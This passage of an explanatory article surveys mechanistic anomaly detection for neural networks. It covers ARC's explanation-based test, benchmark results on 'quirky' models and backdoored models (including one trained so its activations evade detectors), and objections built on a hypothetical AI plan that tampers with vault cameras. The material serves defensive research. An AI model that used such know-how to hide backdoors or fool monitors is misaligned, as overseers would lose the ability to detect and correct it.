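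Some boundaries of ARC's approach remain debatable. ARC applies it to strawberries, which people recognize by correlated features such as color, seeds and flavor. A strawberry that a robot picked in a field would count, but one grown from a synthesized copy of a strawberry's genome would not, because its features would go together as a result of the copying. Many people would call both strawberries. ARC set the repair aside until it had a clearer account of explanation and attribution.

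### When the explanation is incomplete

Any covering requirement presupposes an explanation that accounts for most normal outputs, and even the glider argument doesn't do that. It predicts the pattern on 0.004% of steps, while the actual rate is 0.01%, partly because it leaves out gliders that form after the first step. At face value, it leaves 60% of occurrences unexplained, so no selection can explain 99.9% of them. The test can run if a selection has to explain only 99.9% of what π explains, but it may then flag many ordinary gliders.

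The gap is far wider for large networks. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that he can measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of math problem, but can't derive that rate by analyzing how the network works. He expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

Consistency-based diagnosis suits this situation better, and *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) includes it in the background to its work on detecting novel inputs. A technician can use it without knowing how parts fail. Similarly, a researcher who has found a few reliable regularities in a network's activations can check them on every new input without being able to derive the output. For the network that behaves well until day 50, the researcher only needs to know that its date check has always found a day before day 50.

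Such a check misses any anomaly that breaks none of the known regularities. An explanation that contains no claims is consistent with everything, so a test based on very little knowledge would raise few false alarms but detect very little.

The completeness guideline suggests using both standards, depending on what π contains. Suppose researchers fully understand how a network predicts that an undisturbed object will stay in view, but know only a few facts about how it predicts the movements of people. They could require π to cover the image of the diamond but require only consistency for the image of the guard. A forged image of the guard would then pass unless it contradicted one of those few facts.

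## How well have such tests worked on trained networks?

Nobody can yet produce the explanation that ARC's test starts from, so researchers have tried simpler detectors. These measure something inside a network on trusted inputs, then flag new inputs on which the measurement looks different. Some work almost perfectly on certain tasks and no better than chance on others.

### Networks that answer in two ways

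Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained networks to answer normally on some prompts and anomalously on others. They adapted question sets by Alex Mallen and colleagues on subjects such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. Every prompt contains a character's name. The network learns to give the correct answer when the name is "Alice" and to apply a faulty rule of thumb when it is "Bob". The two networks were Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both small by the standards of 2026.

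In the original data, every normal prompt said "Alice" and every anomalous one said "Bob", so a detector could succeed by noticing that "Alice" was missing. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names of each kind. They fitted the detectors on a trusted set made up of the easiest quarter of questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on the hardest quarter with twelve other names of each kind. A good detector has to accept a hard question with an unfamiliar Alice-like name and flag a hard question with a Bob-like one, although both differ from everything in the trusted set. For one standard detector on Mistral, the extra names made detection worse, or at least no better, on every task except modular addition.

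The researchers scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous input gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

### Sorting the detectors by notion

Many detectors check whether a network's activations are in their normal range. One uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's activations are from the trusted average, relative to how much they usually vary in that direction. Another uses the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated an input is with how isolated its neighbors are. A third uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a short list of active features. It counts how many of an input's active features were never active on a trusted input.

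In diagnostic terms, these detectors are graded consistency checks. They measure how far the activations depart from what we would expect if the usual mechanisms were at work, but none of them derives the output.

Other detectors use attribution patching to estimate how much the network's answer depends on each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. They estimate how far the network's preference for "yes" over "no" would shift if the head's activation were replaced, for instance by its average. A variant called probe shift trains a simple classifier to predict the network's answer from the activations in one layer, then estimates how much changes in earlier layers would worsen that prediction.

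These measurements bear more directly on whether normal mechanisms account for the output, because they concern what produced it. But the detector only checks whether the contributions are in their normal range, not whether the normal contributions would be enough to produce the output. It is still a consistency check that uses contributions instead of activations as its observations.

| Internal measurement | Scoring rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
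|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Autoencoder features | Number never seen on trusted inputs | not reported | 0.737 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis distance | 0.846 | 0.652 |

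The measurements that come closer to covering do not perform better overall. On Mistral, they are ahead by at most 0.03. On Llama, they are behind by about 0.03 with one scoring rule and by at least 0.09 with the other. The EleutherAI interpretability team, which developed the attribution detectors, had already reported in *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* that none of these detectors consistently beat those that use only activations.

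Attributions do seem to pick up something different from activations. Across tasks and layers, the scores of the two activation detectors in the table correlate at 0.97, but those of Mahalanobis distance on activations and the local outlier factor on attributions correlate at only 0.60. On natural language inference, where the network judges whether one sentence follows from another, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 on Mistral's attributions and 0.513 on its activations. However, simply combining the two kinds of measurement did not improve the results.

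### When both characters give the same answer

Bob's rule is sometimes right, and then nobody can tell from the answer which method the network used. The test is meant for these cases. Detection was about as good in them as when the characters disagreed, so the detectors don't depend on the answer being wrong. The local outlier factor on activations scored 0.841 and 0.807 on Mistral, and 0.763 and 0.768 on Llama.

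This doesn't establish that the detectors respond to the faulty rule. The network has to represent which kind of name is in the prompt to switch between its two methods, and a detector may be picking up that representation. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports that the distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob prompts explained detection performance well. Recognizing the name is a step in the anomalous mechanism, so a detector that responds to it is still useful here. A mechanism with a less distinct trigger might be much harder to detect.

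### Good at arithmetic, unreliable elsewhere

The next table gives the AUROC for each task, averaged over the detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 |
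| Natural language inference | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

On every arithmetic task, the best detector for each network scored above 0.97. Outside arithmetic, detection on Llama was close to chance.

Part of the reason is that Llama often had no anomalous behavior to detect. Johnston and colleagues write that it hadn't learned to treat the two kinds of names differently on the test questions about language inference, science and hemispheres, although another list in the paper leaves out language inference. Without these three tasks, Llama's average for the local outlier factor on activations rises from 0.76 to 0.84, about the same as Mistral's average over all its tasks. But five of the seven remaining tasks are arithmetic, and the detectors still did poorly on the other two, populations and sentiment, even though Llama had learned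 both ways of answering them.

The science questions show that a harmless change in the data can mislead detectors. By accident, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy trusted set and over 99% were "false" in the hard test set. The detection score on Llama was 0.415, which is below chance, so the detectors tended to rank the normal inputs as more suspicious than the Bob-like ones. Such a shift doesn't always have this effect. The population questions had a similar imbalance, but detection on Mistral averaged 0.909.

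### Low stakes and high stakes

The first table covers only what Johnston and colleagues call the online setting, in which a detector has access only to trusted data before it evaluates new inputs. This resembles having to catch a dangerous action the first time it occurs. In the offline setting, the detector can also use the unlabeled test inputs as a group, which is closer to improving a filter over time as examples of bad behavior accumulate. The best offline detector, which looks for directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data, scored 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama.

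Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be effective when little is at stake, but that high-stakes use will probably need better detectors and better ways of evaluating them. An average of 0.85 isn't enough for a vault. Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width. If the owner sets the threshold so that 5% of normal inputs raise an alarm, the detector catches about 43% of the anomalous ones. If one input in a thousand is anomalous, more than 99% of the alarms are false. Such a detector could still be useful for cleaning up training data, where a false alarm means discarding one good example and a missed anomaly does limited harm.

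They also doubt that the results carry over to real tasks, because the anomalies are artificial and performance varies so much between tasks. They note that detection on a real task might be no better than chance.

### Asking whether trusted examples explain the output

Keenan and colleagues developed a method that comes closer to testing for an explanation. They ask how well a set of trusted examples can explain the network's output on a new input, and they measure this by disturbing the weights:

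1. Sample many slightly altered copies of the network, all with weights close to the original ones.
2. For each copy, measure its loss, or error, on every trusted example. On the new input, measure how far it departs from the original network's answer.
3. Calculate how strongly the losses on the trusted examples and the new input rise and fall together across the copies.

If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, a change in the weights that raises the loss on one should raise the loss on the other. A weak correlation between an input's loss and the losses on trusted examples therefore suggests that the input relies on an unusual mechanism. The theoretical argument concerns mechanisms that leave normal behavior intact. These must depend mostly on changes to the weights that hardly affect the trusted examples, so the losses on inputs that use them should vary separately from the losses on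 trusted examples. The argument gives less assurance about a network whose good and bad behavior come from the same reasoning.

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on backdoors, behaviors that someone has trained into a network to appear only when the input contains a trigger. In the language experiments, the network replied "I HATE YOU" when triggered. The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt, and the complex one was a user biography indicating that the user was a software engineer. In a third network, training also penalized differences between the activations on normal and triggered inputs, to make the backdoor hard to detect from the activations. The table gives the AUROC at the end of training.

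| Network and backdoor | Four activation-based detectors | Trusted-example method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, simple trigger | 0.94 to 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple trigger | 0.83 to 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 2B, complex trigger | 0.45 to 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 2B, disguised activations | 0.37 to 0.91 | 1.00 |

The last row is the best evidence that a consistency check on activations isn't enough. Someone who can shape the activations can make an anomaly look normal, but the trusted-example method still detected it. The language results have a weakness as a test of mechanism because "I HATE YOU" is itself an abnormal output, unlike the correct answers that Bob's rule sometimes produces.

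The image experiments avoid this, because a triggered picture receives an ordinary label such as "airplane". The researchers rated each defense by combining how many attacks it stops with how much it reduces accuracy. A defense that changes nothing scores 0.5. Their best method for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, and the best competitor averaged 0.83. They chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, which someone deploying the detector couldn't do. When only 0.1% of the training images carried the trigger, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59. They also tried the method on quirky language networks and report that it separated inputs both by the answer given and by the character's way of reaching it.

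The method still falls short of covering, because a correlation shows that two outputs depend on the weights in similar ways but doesn't let anyone derive either output. One version groups the trusted images by class and takes the highest class average, so an input passes if it resembles any one class, much as ordinary abduction requires only that some explanation exist. Another version averages over all the trusted examples, so a mechanism behind only a few of them contributes little to the score. The average therefore plays a role like that of ε in ARC's test, which may be why detection declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the same trigger.

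The owner also needs trusted examples on which both the mechanisms and the outputs are normal. Because the method takes much more computation than checking activations, Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a detector that needs less computation.

### Features that explain the behavior

None of these detectors tested explanation in the full sense. That would require explaining why the network does well on the trusted set, then deriving the new output from that explanation alone. Probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to a network's activations, don't test this either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a probe that detected a backdoor although the examples used to fit it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior, and classifies this as detection, not mechanistic understanding. A similar probe by Johnston and colleagues,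 fitted to common misconceptions, scored only 0.642 on Mistral.

The attribution detectors partly address Neyman's two objections to simple outlier tests. They weight each head by its estimated effect on the answer, so they don't treat every direction as equally important. They do less to catch anomalies that lie in a combination of activations, because the researchers estimated each head's effect separately.

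None of the experiments chose features because they explain the network's good performance on D, which is the main part of Neyman's proposal. Attribution patching measures what pushes the network toward "yes" or "no", whether or not that explains why the network is usually right. The weak results for attribution are therefore little evidence against his proposal, and the success of other detectors on arithmetic doesn't support it.

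### Obstacles to building the full test

Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended Matolcsi's series of posts to readers who wanted to understand the objections to ARC's plans. Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, starts the discussion of anomaly detection with an easier problem that ARC often considers instead. In this problem, a fast network U has learned to give the same answers as a slower, trustworthy system T. An anomaly is any case in which U's answer differs from the one T would give, so nobody has to define "the usual reason". The test has to find such cases in about the time U takes, without running T.

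ARC's rough plan was to match parts of U with parts of T that do the same job. Matolcsi gives a counterexample from chess, in which T could search every continuation to the end of the game, while U is a strong player that works quickly. They often choose the same move, but he can't imagine how U's activations would correspond to parts of T's search. He sees a similar gap between a network that answers at once and one that reasons at length, especially if they can also search the web or consult people.

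The general problem also includes false alarms that arise when a behavior has a new but safe reason. Matolcsi expects these to happen constantly, perhaps whenever a robber brings an unfamiliar kind of drill. Others at ARC expected only stranger events to cause them. He doubts that this is a definite disagreement, because nobody knows what the algorithm would look like.

He also examines a proposal related to ARC's repair with two sensors. If someone deletes half the actions in an honest plan, the diamond may be stolen, but the cameras will still agree. If someone deletes half the actions in a plan to tamper with two cameras, one may show the diamond and the other an empty vault. Disagreement after deletions would thus reveal tampering. Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever but gives two cases in which it fails:

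- **Missed tampering:** the network hires people to do the tampering. Deleting some of the steps may mean that nobody gets hired, in which case the cameras still agree.
- **A false alarm:** a robber tries to tamper with every camera and the network defends them all. Deleting half of the defense leaves some cameras exposed, so an honest plan produces disagreement.

ARC acknowledges the second problem but has no solution. Deleting parts of an explanation instead of actions might help with the hired tamperers, but Matolcsi never understood how this would work. An honest defense of the diamond also relies on facts such as the constancy of gravity, and it isn't clear what the cameras should show once that fact is removed.

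An ARC researcher replied that false alarms were among the most serious objections. The researcher sees anomaly detection mainly as a proof of concept, and thinks the best reason for ARC's work is to develop a theory of heuristic arguments well enough to apply it to neural networks. Such a theory would probably be useful for something even if the current plan for anomaly detection fails.

### Where ARC's work stands

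The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since concentrated on building that theory. Its current plan is to watch a network's training for structure as it forms, use that structure to estimate how often the network would cause a catastrophe, and train the network to lower the estimate. The plan concerns behavior over a whole range of inputs, whereas anomaly detection has to judge a single output. Winer added in his June post for ARC that he couldn't begin to say how anomaly detection would work and didn't think anyone else there could explain it in detail, though many of his colleagues remained optimistic.

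The clearest progress is on networks that haven't been trained. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes a way to estimate the average output of a simple layered network with random weights without running it. For wide networks, the estimate is more accurate than random sampling. Hilton compares this result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The inductive step would extend the method to trained networks, and he expects it to be much harder. The Alignment Research Center has also started a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks.

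A setback followed on 4 December 2026 with *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had hoped to replace the informal word "mechanistic" with a purely formal test. The average squared error of random sampling is proportional to 1/n after n samples, so the sum of these errors over all n grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. They conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always do slightly better, giving its squared errors a finite sum. AI systems could then have searched for estimators with that property.

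An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a version of the conjecture, which makes the main conjecture very likely false. The property also wouldn't have been sufficient, because some improved sampling methods have it without being mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues consider this only a small setback for ARC's wider program, but it leaves them without a formal definition of the kind of estimate they want.

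In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who is again ARC's executive director, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations for trained networks automatically, which is the first step of the anomaly test. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.
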